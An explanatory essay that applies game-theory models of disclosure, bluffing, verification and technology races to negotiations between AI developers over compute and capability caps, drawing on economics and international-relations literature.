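# Strategic disclosure of capability and compute in repeated negotiations between AI developers

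## The talks, the hidden information and the basic concepts

Strategic disclosure is a party's choice of what to reveal, and when, about something the other side wants to know. In talks between AI developers, this information is mostly how capable a company's models are and how much computing power (compute) it has for building its next model.

Picture two developers discussing a cap on training: neither would train a model with more than some agreed amount of compute. One of them finished a model two months ago that beats anything on the market, and has not released it. It also runs 1.5 million top-end AI chips, where the other believes it runs a million. If it admits this, the other side learns how far behind it is, and may ask for a tighter cap or walk out and buy chips. If it keeps quiet, it may get a cap that freezes its own lead in place, signed by a company that does not know there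 is a lead. And the two will meet again in three months. The company that knows its own position is the informed developer; the one that has to guess is the counterpart. (In life each side is usually both. Taking one side's secret at a time keeps the reasoning manageable.)

Some talks of this general kind are under way between companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Other talks are between states. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to gather a coalition of governments willing to regulate AI, according to The National's *King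 Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### What a developer can hide

Four things matter at the table: the capability of internal models, compute holdings, the efficiency of algorithms, and plans.

Capability is what a model can do on real problems. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish it from performance, a directly measured quantity such as error on a test set. A capability can appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly with better training, so even the informed developer knows its own position only roughly. ChatGPT, for example, seems to have surprised the people who built it, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog.

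Employees still know much more than outsiders, and know it earlier. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck thinks competition has since shortened these gaps, and estimates that inside access now gives about two and a half months of foresight. This is one researcher's guess, and it measures how useful the information is for making AI go well, not how useful it would be to a rival in a negotiation. The talks would matter most if one company got far enough ahead to stop worrying about releasing first, and Buck warns that the gap could widen again in that case.

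A developer can show capability without giving away the model, either by letting the counterpart set the model problems or by publishing a score. OpenAI published scores in November 2026, when its chief scientist released the company's internal log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token, or chunk of text, so lower is better. Pachocki conceded that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. But one score leaves a lot out. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, scores on a broad capability index rose at a fixed log-perplexity about half as fast as the best open-weight models' scores did. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

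A developer can prove that it has a strong model far more easily than it can prove that it has no stronger one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already scatters copies over many chips and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte.

Compute is easier to see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates compute as easy for outsiders to detect and count, and trained models as hard. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Some could sit underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding the building does not show what is running in it. But cloud companies know something about what developers run, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware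 from them. SpaceX, which has a frontier lab of its own, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a competitor already knows some of what they might like to hide.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each lab's compute from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. It puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work), with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The ranges overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which lab had more compute. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and other uses.

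Compute figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a figure that was accurate when disclosed is too low by a factor of 1.4 after three months and by a factor of two after six. A developer does not lose its chips by disclosing them, since a counterpart that has counted a cluster still cannot train on it. But the developer may have more chips elsewhere that were not counted. Barnett raises the possibility that states expecting a ban would stockpile chips in advance and refuse to open military data centres to anyone.

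The performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on its algorithms. Pilz and colleagues write this as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget, p the resulting performance and f the algorithmic efficiency, which improves with time. The rate of improvement is seriously disputed. Barnett collects estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold. A developer one year ahead in algorithms would therefore need a third of its rival's compute to match it on the low estimate, and a sixtieth on the high one. A counterpart that counted every chip correctly could still misjudge the developer's capability.

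Research staff know these secrets, and the secrets leak. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws (a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data) before DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept fairly quiet about how to train models to reason step by step, and Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. Buck doubts that companies hold many such secrets, since open-weight models trail the closed ones by so little. Secrets also lose value as everyone else improves. A trick that halves the compute needed is equivalent to less than eight months of general progress on the threefold estimate, and about two months on the sixtyfold one.

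But an algorithm is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because explaining it gives it away and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, nobody can take back an idea once it is published. The developer can show only the result, a good score from a small amount of compute, and must then prove that it really used so little.

Only a few executives or officials know a developer's plans, and they can change those plans quickly. Often they have no evidence of the plans that they could show. Spending gives a partial view. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But a contract for chips does not determine how the buyer will use them under a cap.

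### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists call all this hidden information the developer's *type*. The informed developer is a strong type if its hidden capability or compute is high, and a weak type if it is low. Using only two types is crude, but it is enough to show how the reasoning works.

In a hypothetical version of the cap example, the counterpart proposes a tight cap and keeps a looser one in reserve. The informed developer signs or refuses. If it refuses, the counterpart either offers the looser cap, which the developer signs, or ends the talks, in which case both sides race.

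| Outcome | Worth to a strong type | Worth to a weak type | Worth to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cap | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Loose cap | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Talks fail, both race | 55 | 30 | 24 against a strong type, 56 against a weak one |

The last row lists the *outside options*, what each party gets without a deal. The strong type has a good outside option because it expects to do well in a race.

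Before anything happens, the counterpart believes that the informed developer is strong with probability 25%. This is its *prior belief*. A strong type always refuses the tight cap, since 40 is less than 55. Suppose that a weak type also refuses one time in three, as a bluff. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a belief on new evidence: weigh each type by how likely it was to do what the counterpart has just seen. Of 100 such developers, 25 are strong and all 25 refuse; 75 are weak and 25 of them refuse. Half of the refusers are strong, so a refusal moves the belief from 25% to 50%:

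P(strong | refusal) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5

A signature moves it to zero, because no strong type signs.

With these payoffs, one in three is the only rate of bluffing that can last. If weak types never bluffed, a refusal would prove strength, and the counterpart would always concede, because conceding is worth 40 to it and racing a strong type only 24. Every weak type would then want to refuse and collect 60, so this *separating* behaviour, in which the types act differently and so reveal which they are, could not last. If weak types always bluffed, both types would act alike, which is called *pooling*. The counterpart would learn nothing from a refusal, and its belief would stay at 25%. Racing would be worth 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 56 = 48 to it, more than the 40 it gets by conceding, so it would leave the talks and race. The bluffer would then get 30, less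 than the 40 it would have got by signing.

If the weak type bluffs one time in three, the counterpart's belief after a refusal is 50%, and conceding and racing are each worth 40 to it. If the counterpart then concedes one time in three, a bluff is worth 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 30 = 40 to the weak type, the same as signing. This is an *equilibrium* because neither party can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and the counterpart's beliefs are consistent with how the other party behaves.

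Half of all negotiations lead to a refusal, and two thirds of those refusals end in a race, so a third of the talks fail. In each failure, both parties would have preferred a cap to the race. This is the loose cap if the developer is strong and the tight cap if it is weak. Both parties act sensibly, but the talks fail because the counterpart cannot tell whether the developer is strong or weak.

### Words and evidence

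The strong type would like to say that it is strong and be done with it. But a weak type would say the same for the sake of the loose cap, so the counterpart has no reason to listen. (With other payoffs a strong developer may prefer to pass for weak, as in the scene with the unreleased model.)

*Cheap talk* is a claim that a party can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. *Hard information* is a claim that comes with evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, uses this distinction to divide most theoretical work on direct communication into a branch where a party can withhold evidence but cannot lie and a branch where it can say whatever it likes.

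Cheap talk can convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who talks freely to a receiver, who then acts. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the interval that contains the truth, such as "between one and two million chips". The closer the two parties' preferences, the more the receiver can learn from talk alone.

The kind of claim a developer can make depends on what it is hiding. A chip count becomes hard information once somebody can inspect the chips, and technical checks may also make some facts about training hard information. A statement about next year's plans will mostly remain cheap talk.

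### When the talks repeat

A party that expects to negotiate again has to weigh later rounds against the present one. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round. At 0.9, a gain of 60 in the next round counts as 54 now. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round, so a developer that expects to win the race within a year has a low one.

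In a single round, the weak type that signs the tight cap gets 40. In a repeated negotiation, signing also reveals that it is weak, so next time the counterpart can draft a still tighter cap, worth barely more than the 30 that the developer would get from racing. The developer then gets about 10 less in every later round than one that could have kept getting 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, more than twice the 40 it got from signing. With a factor of 0.5, their present value is only 10. The more a party cares about the future, the more it loses by being honest now, and the bluffing rate from the single round no longer holds.

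However, the hidden quantity changes between rounds, and the faster it changes, the less a developer loses by revealing it. Suppose that from one meeting to the next a strong developer becomes weak with probability 30%, because rivals catch up, and a weak one becomes strong with probability 10%. A developer that proved itself weak today is then strong with probability 10% at the next meeting, 16% at the one after and nearly 20% at the third, moving back towards the counterpart's initial estimate of 25%. If the damage from revealing its weakness fades at the same rate, the loss of 90 shrinks to about 12.

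Private facts go out of date at different speeds. A chip count is old within months, but a developer can stay ahead for longer than any one count stays accurate. Pilz and colleagues argue that if efficiency gains reach everybody equally, the largest investors in compute keep their lead even as older capabilities spread to others. An algorithm is different because a counterpart that learns it can use it, so the informed developer enters the next round with less of an advantage to hide.

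## When revealing or concealing pays in a single round

If the two sides meet only once, a developer with evidence of its own capability would presumably like to show it when it is flattering and withhold it when it isn't. But the counterpart knows this and can draw conclusions from silence.

### Why silence gives a developer away

In a single-round model, a developer's capability lies between 0 and 1, and its counterpart initially considers every value equally likely. The counterpart concedes more when it believes the developer is more capable, so the developer benefits from appearing strong. The developer can either prove its exact capability or say nothing, and it cannot forge the proof.

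Suppose that only developers with capability above 0.9 disclose it. The silent developers then average 0.45, so the counterpart treats each of them as a 0.45. A developer at 0.8 would do better to disclose, as would everyone else above 0.45. Once they do, the remaining silent developers average 0.225, so everyone above 0.225 discloses too. This continues until no developer with any capability gains by staying silent. The same happens from any starting point, because in any silent group whose members differ, the most capable member is above the average and would do better to disclose.

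Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who can omit any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version the same year. Economists have since tested in laboratories whether real people reason this far.

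Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, if a developer publishes five of twenty comparable benchmark scores, a counterpart could infer that the other fifteen are probably no better than the lowest of the five.

All this depends on Milgrom's strong assumption that the buyer can check both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer can often show the data, but it can rarely prove that it has no stronger model. This hardly matters when a developer benefits from looking strong, since it only has to prove that it has *at least* a certain amount. But when developers benefit from looking weak, a weak developer has to prove that it has *no more* than it admits, which it can't do. So unraveling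 reveals strength much more readily than weakness.

### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even information that competitors could not use against them, such as earnings forecasts. The explanation from this work, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

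Keep the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose now that evidence of the developer's capability exists only half the time, whatever the capability is. A developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. The counterpart concedes in proportion to the capability it expects. Let T be the capability above which a developer with evidence shows it. Two groups stay silent. Half of all developers have no evidence, and they average 1/2. A further share, T/2, have evidence that puts them below T, and they average T/2. The counterpart therefore expects this of a silent developer:

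E(capability | silence) = (1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A developer exactly at T must get the same payoff, T, from disclosing its evidence as from staying silent. Setting the expression equal to T gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers whose evidence shows a value below 0.41 stay silent, and the counterpart values every silent developer at 0.41.

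In this equilibrium, seven in ten developers stay silent. Seven in ten of those have no evidence to disclose, and the rest have evidence but withhold it. Those withholding evidence average 0.21 but are treated as if they were at 0.41. This hurts the developers without evidence, which average 0.5 but are also treated as if they were at 0.41. A developer at 0.9 that hasn't finished its tests loses more than half of what it could have got.

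A little doubt is enough to stop the unraveling. If p is the chance that no evidence exists, the threshold is √p / (1 + √p). This is 0.24 when p is 10%, and still 0.09 when p is 1%.

If a developer benefits from looking weak, the same calculation applies in reverse. Developers with evidence that they are below about 0.59 reveal it, those above 0.59 stay silent, and the counterpart treats a silent developer as if it were at 0.59. This generously assumes that half of all developers could prove how weak they are.

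Dye's reasoning seems to fit AI capability better than compute. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, thinks it suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings guidance less well, since a firm can hardly know nothing about its own earnings. Compute looks like earnings, because no developer can plausibly claim not to know roughly how many chips it has. A counterpart should therefore interpret silence about chips unfavorably, unless disclosure is costly. Capability looks more like a drug trial, because testing a model takes time. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the more general point that unraveling stops working once the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. A developer that expects an awkward result can also decide not to run the test, and then truthfully say that it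 doesn't have the result.

### When disclosure is costly, or has two audiences

Suppose instead that every developer has evidence but loses c by showing it. A developer then shows it only if the gain over staying silent at least offsets that loss. Smith, following Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), defines the disclosure threshold T by T − c = E(capability | capability ≤ T). On the scale used here, that expectation is T/2, so T = 2c. When c is 0.1, developers with capability below 0.2 stay silent, and when c is 0.5 or more, no developers disclose.

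The counterpart isn't fooled on average, because it knows that every silent developer is hiding something, but it can't tell a developer at 0.05 from one at 0.15. Smith points out that the developer would be better off if it could commit never to disclose. Disclosing gains it nothing on average, and it bears the cost of doing so.

The cost of disclosure may be the inspector's fee or the harm from what competitors do with the information. Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that a fixed cost ignores how good the news is. This criticism seems right for AI developers, since a developer loses far more by explaining a brilliant training method than by explaining a mediocre one.

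A better guide is whether the good news discourages or encourages competitors. A developer wants everyone to hear discouraging news, so the unraveling goes ahead, but it has a reason to hide encouraging news. News that a developer has secured a large supply of chips mostly discourages competitors. News that some cheap new way of training works encourages them, because every rival learns where to look.

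A developer may want to look strong to one audience and weak to another. Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990) in which a firm wants to impress investors while a potential rival decides whether to enter its market. The firm discloses everything if the rival will probably enter anyway, but may withhold some information if the rival's decision depends on what it discloses. In a related model by Wagenhofer (1990), firms sometimes disclose only middling results, because poor results impress nobody and very good ones prompt others to act against the firm. An AI developer may face both audiences in a single counterpart, which concedes more in negotiations if the developer looks strong but also buys more chips afterwards.

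### How the form of the limit decides the direction of the lie

Whether a developer benefits from looking strong or weak also depends on how the agreement is drafted. For example, a developer might have 1.5 million chips, while its counterpart has one million, declares them honestly, and can't check the developer's figure.

Under a quota, the two developers may run two million chips in total, divided in proportion to what each declares, and meters record how many each one runs. Under a common ceiling, neither may keep more than one million chips, and inspectors watch the declared surplus being scrapped but cannot search for undeclared chips. The table shows how many million chips the developer can use afterwards.

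| Form of the limit | Declares 1.0 | Declares 1.5 (true) | Declares 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota in proportion to declarations | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Common ceiling of one million | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The quota rewards overstatement, and the ceiling rewards understatement.

Small details of drafting can determine whether a developer gains by understating or overstating its holdings. Suppose both sides agree to cut 20% from their declared holdings, and the developer actually holds 1.5 million. If inspectors check only the scrapping, it can declare 1.0 million, scrap 200,000 and keep 1.3 million, instead of the 1.2 million it would keep after an honest declaration. If inspectors check only what is still running, it can declare 1.875 million, which entitles it to run all 1.5 million and scrap nothing.

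Overstating compute is easier to catch than understating it, because the counterpart can ask to see the claimed chips rather than having to search for chips that may not exist. A proportional quota therefore fits the unraveling argument, since every developer wants to show all the chips it has. But it also gives developers a reason to buy as many chips as they can before the signing. With limits on capability, the incentive to exaggerate or understate also depends on the rule. A developer gains room by exaggerating its model if the parties agree not to go beyond the strongest model that exists today, but it gains by playing its model down if they agree to shelve every model above a fixed level.

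### Why rivals don't just tell each other

Political scientists came to this problem by studying why wars happen. War is expensive, so two states that knew each other's strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that states may fail to share this information because each also wants a good settlement for itself. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions, or conceal either to avoid exposing a weak point, spoiling a surprise attack or looking like the aggressor.

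In Fearon's model, one state seizes part of what is in dispute, and the other gives way or fights. If the first state knew exactly how much the second would tolerate, it would take that much and avoid war. If it doesn't know, and war isn't too costly for it, its best choice carries some risk of war. The second state can't reduce that risk by announcing its resolve beforehand, because the announcement is cheap talk and the first state ignores it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

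An act such as mobilising troops can show that a state is strong or determined if a weaker or less determined state would not risk it, but it may also make war more likely. Fearon is less sure about concealment. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon thinks it plausible that secrecy about capabilities explains some disagreements of this kind, but concedes that nobody had worked out the logic.

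Suppose a developer has used a new training method to build an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks. If the counterpart can only concede or race, the developer wants to look as strong as possible, so the counterpart will discount whatever it says without proof. But the counterpart may also be able to repair its networks, or work out the method and train a similar model. In that case, being believed could also hurt the developer.

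### Hiding strength in case the talks fail

In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains why a state might hide its strength, starting from a puzzle about the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to keep American forces from conquering North Korea. It moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country and hid them so well that, in late November, American commanders put Chinese strength at no more than about 70,000. The UN forces, over 440,000 strong, advanced, and a mass Chinese counterattack shattered their offensive. China might have deterred the advance if it had revealed its army earlier. But that army was very vulnerable to air attack, and if deterrence had failed, China would have had to fight without surprise.

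In Slantchev's model, one side demands a share of a prize. The other side can accept or fight, and if it chooses to fight, it can first spend money to mobilise. Mobilising is worth the money only against a strong opponent.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that mobilising costs 0.15 of the prize. It cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, and a weak one's only from 40% to 35%. If q is the probability that the opponent is strong, mobilising pays when

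0.30q + 0.05(1 − q) > 0.15,

which means when q is above 40%. Suppose that the counterpart starts out at 60%. A strong type can then imitate a weak one 44% of the time, because a modest demand will leave the counterpart thinking that strength is just 40% likely. If fighting costs each side a further 0.10, the modest demand is for 66% of the prize, and the counterpart accepts it. A strong type that reveals itself can ask for 75%, but about a quarter of the time the counterpart refuses, mobilises and fights. To the strong type the two choices are worth the same, so it sometimes makes one and sometimes the other. (With other numbers, a strong type would rather fight than settle for the modest terms. It then feigns weakness hoping that the counterpart will refuse and fight unprepared.)

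A strong type feigns weakness less often when surprise is worth more, because the counterpart also sees the danger and takes precautions on weaker suspicions. If the strong type would beat an unprepared counterpart 95% of the time instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the counterpart mobilises once it thinks strength is 25% likely. The strong type can then feign weakness only 22% of the time.

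Slantchev's conditions are fairly demanding for an AI developer. The counterpart must have an effective response that it will make only if it is sufficiently worried. Rebuilding the security of all its networks might be such a response to the hacking model, and so might a rush order for chips. Installing a few software updates would not be, because it takes so little effort that the counterpart will do it anyway. If no response could take effect before the race was decided, the developer would lose nothing by showing its strength.

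### Showing strength so that the rival gives up

In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, Paarporn and Brown (2022) study a contest in which showing strength keeps the opponent from competing. Two players divide resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. One player has either a high or a low budget and sends a signal about it. The other player then decides how many resources to buy.

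Suppose the battlefields are worth 1 in total, the informed player's budget is 1.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the opponent pays 0.5 per unit of resources. The opponent stays out if it expects to face a budget of 1.0 or more. Without a signal it expects 0.85, so it competes. The informed player does best by signalling "high" whenever its budget is high and 40% of the time when it is low. A "high" signal then raises the expected budget to exactly 1.0, and the opponent stays out in 70% of cases. Signalling can nearly double the informed player's payoff in the most favourable cases, but it adds nothing if resources are so cheap that even a high budget wouldn't deter the opponent.

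The informed player has to commit itself to this policy before it learns its own budget, and the opponent has to know the policy. A developer might come close by agreeing in advance to publish the results of an outside test with a known error rate. Paarporn and Brown also assume that a player with a high budget never pretends to have a low one, as no competitor would want to look weaker than it is. In Slantchev's model a competitor often does. The disagreement comes down to what a rival does when it learns that it is behind. If it gives up, the strong type should show its strength, and if it mobilises, the strong type has a reason to hide. A start-up might well give up, but a government that thinks its security is at stake probably won't. (Whether it would also cut back on safety in order to catch up is a further matter.)

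### Capabilities that a rival can counter or copy

Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest asking how unique such a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, Washington published its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. This ability to intercept signals was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the expensive overhaul needed to counter it.

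Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, apply this to long peacetime competition, where a state has time to benefit politically from looking strong. They find that a state is more likely to signal a secret capability if it might be able to duplicate that capability, so that losing it would not be a disaster, and if the adversary might be unable to respond.

A middle course is to show a capability's effect and hide its mechanism. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Much of what is known about the deception comes from one of the people who ran it, so the case deserves some caution. The naval strategist James Holmes, reviewing the later paper in *Article Review 145* (2020), recommends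 the same approach. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range without publishing the missile's technical data. Holmes adds that total secrecy also harms military performance, since crews that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will use it badly.

This reasoning applies well to the hacking model. If a developer demonstrates the model by breaking into the counterpart's own network, the counterpart can easily repair the flaw the model used, and the developer can no longer exploit it. The developer can instead let the counterpart build a test network and watch the model break in. This proves that the model can hack but reveals less about which flaws to repair, though the counterpart does learn that it should start looking.

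A developer that reveals a capability risks having it copied as well as countered. Unlike a countered weapon, a copied training method still works, but it no longer gives its inventor a lead. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that technology spreads in this way. Copying may be the larger risk for AI, because a rival that knows a result is possible will search harder for the method. But secrecy is worth little if competitors will find the method within a few months anyway. A developer in that position does better to show the result while it is still impressive and keep the method secret for as long as it can.

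### When a weak developer gains by leaving the question open

A weak developer can also refuse inspection and leave its counterpart unsure what it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can turn inspectors away. Doubt about its weapons protects it to some extent, so it has less reason to acquire them. An inspection regime that removed this doubt could therefore lead to more weapons.

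However, the doubt can also lead to serious mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström write in another summary of the paper that ambiguity does not always protect the small power from attack. It did not protect Iraq's government in 2003. Tough messages can bring about inspections when a mistake would be especially harmful, but they always carry a greater risk that the small power will arm. Without that drawback, nothing would prevent tough talk in every case, and it would lose its meaning.

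For a weak AI developer, staying ambiguous would be much cheaper than building the model it hints at, and it gives the counterpart nothing to copy. Ambiguity works only if the counterpart already suspects strongly enough that the developer has such a model. In the previous section's cap example, that suspicion was too weak. If strong and weak developers alike refused inspection, the counterpart would race, and the weak developer would have done better to admit its weakness and sign.

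## Models of technology races with hidden capabilities

A rival that mobilises after learning it is behind may also skip safety work to save time, and a resulting disaster would hurt the developer that disclosed as much as anyone else. Disclosure therefore changes the chance of a disaster as well as the terms of a deal in this section's models.

### Safety against speed

The claim that information can make a race more dangerous goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, AI developers differ in capability and choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The best performer always wins. When the developers strongly want to keep each other from winning, disaster is more likely if everyone's capability is public than if each developer knows only its own.

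Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise this model by adding luck. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability x, equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, so performance is k = x − s. State i then beats state j with probability

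P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to both states. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues call η *enmity*, and it measures how much worse off a state is when its rival wins safely than when it wins safely itself. When η is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a state as a disaster.

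The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a lead in performance turns into a win. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high once the remaining work is mostly engineering. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

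### What changes when the gap is public

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. The formulas are simplest when m is infinite and luck plays no part, as in the 2016 model. A state that knows only its own capability then chooses safety x/(1 + η), up to 1. If capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two states matters. The leader chooses safety Δ/η, again up to 1, and the laggard chooses (1 − η) times as much. The table gives the chance of a disaster for three pairs of rivals when η is 0.9.

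| Capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 and 1.11 (strong and close) | 37% | 90% |
| 1.00 and 0.10 (far apart) | 47% | 0% |
| 0.30 and 0.10 (both weak) | 84% | 78% |

When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state thinks it is probably ahead and can be careful, while a weak one thinks it is probably behind and cuts corners on safety. Making capabilities public can reduce or increase safety. Strong rivals that learn they are nearly equal give up almost all their safety, but a leader that learns its rival is far behind can stop hurrying.

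Because the stronger state wins in both cases, the leader and the laggard both want the winner to be safer. Publicity makes the winner safer if the laggard has less than 1/(1 + η) of the leader's capability, or about 53% when η is 0.9. So both states would gain from publicity when the laggard is far behind and from secrecy when it is close.

But neither developer knows the gap beforehand. If one reveals its own capability, its rival can work out the gap, but the developer that disclosed still can't. If only developers with distant rivals disclosed, silence would be a sign that the race was close, much as in unraveling. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the information as given and leave voluntary disclosure to later work.

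### When publicity lowers the risk

After restoring luck to the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the average risk over all possible pairs, setting µ to 1.44 and η to 0.9. Publicity lowers the risk when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, so publicity can be the more dangerous policy even when luck plays a large part in the race.

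The danger of making capabilities public depends heavily on how far performance, rather than luck, decides the race, because close rivals are very sensitive to this. If a slight lead in performance is enough to win, they take risks to gain one. As luck comes to matter more, a slight lead improves their chances less, and both quickly become careful again. States that know only their own capability expect a wider gap, so their behaviour changes more slowly as the role of luck grows.

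The figure of 6 applies only to that choice of µ and η. With no luck, the formulas give a risk of about 49% in both the private and the public case, so µ = 1.44 is the crossover point. Publicity is more dangerous than secrecy if capabilities vary more widely than this, and less dangerous if they vary less. (The general condition in the August 2023 draft of the paper would put the crossover at about 2.8, which looks like a misprint.) A wider spread makes both cases safer, but risk falls faster in private races. Public races are dangerous whenever the rivals' capabilities are close, while private races are dangerous mainly when both rivals are weak, which becomes rare faster as the spread widens.

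A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows its own. At infinite decisiveness, with the same µ and η, the risk when neither knows is 20%. Each state gives itself an even chance of being ahead and doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. The race model treats safety work and knowledge of capability as separate, but an AI developer can hardly make a model safe without finding out what it can do. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for declining to test models.

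These figures are also based on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are equally dangerous, each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the 20% case, both then cut their safety from 0.80 to 0.44. This version probably fits AI developers better, since the company that comes second also trains powerful models.

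### How well this fits past races

The historical examples fit the argument loosely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the rush. But when the launch of Sputnik showed Washington that the Soviets were further along than it had thought, Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had let drift. South Africa, which tested nothing in public, had assembled six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

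But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and each has other possible explanations. Also, the missile case is about how many weapons a state built, which is only loosely related to how carelessly it built them.

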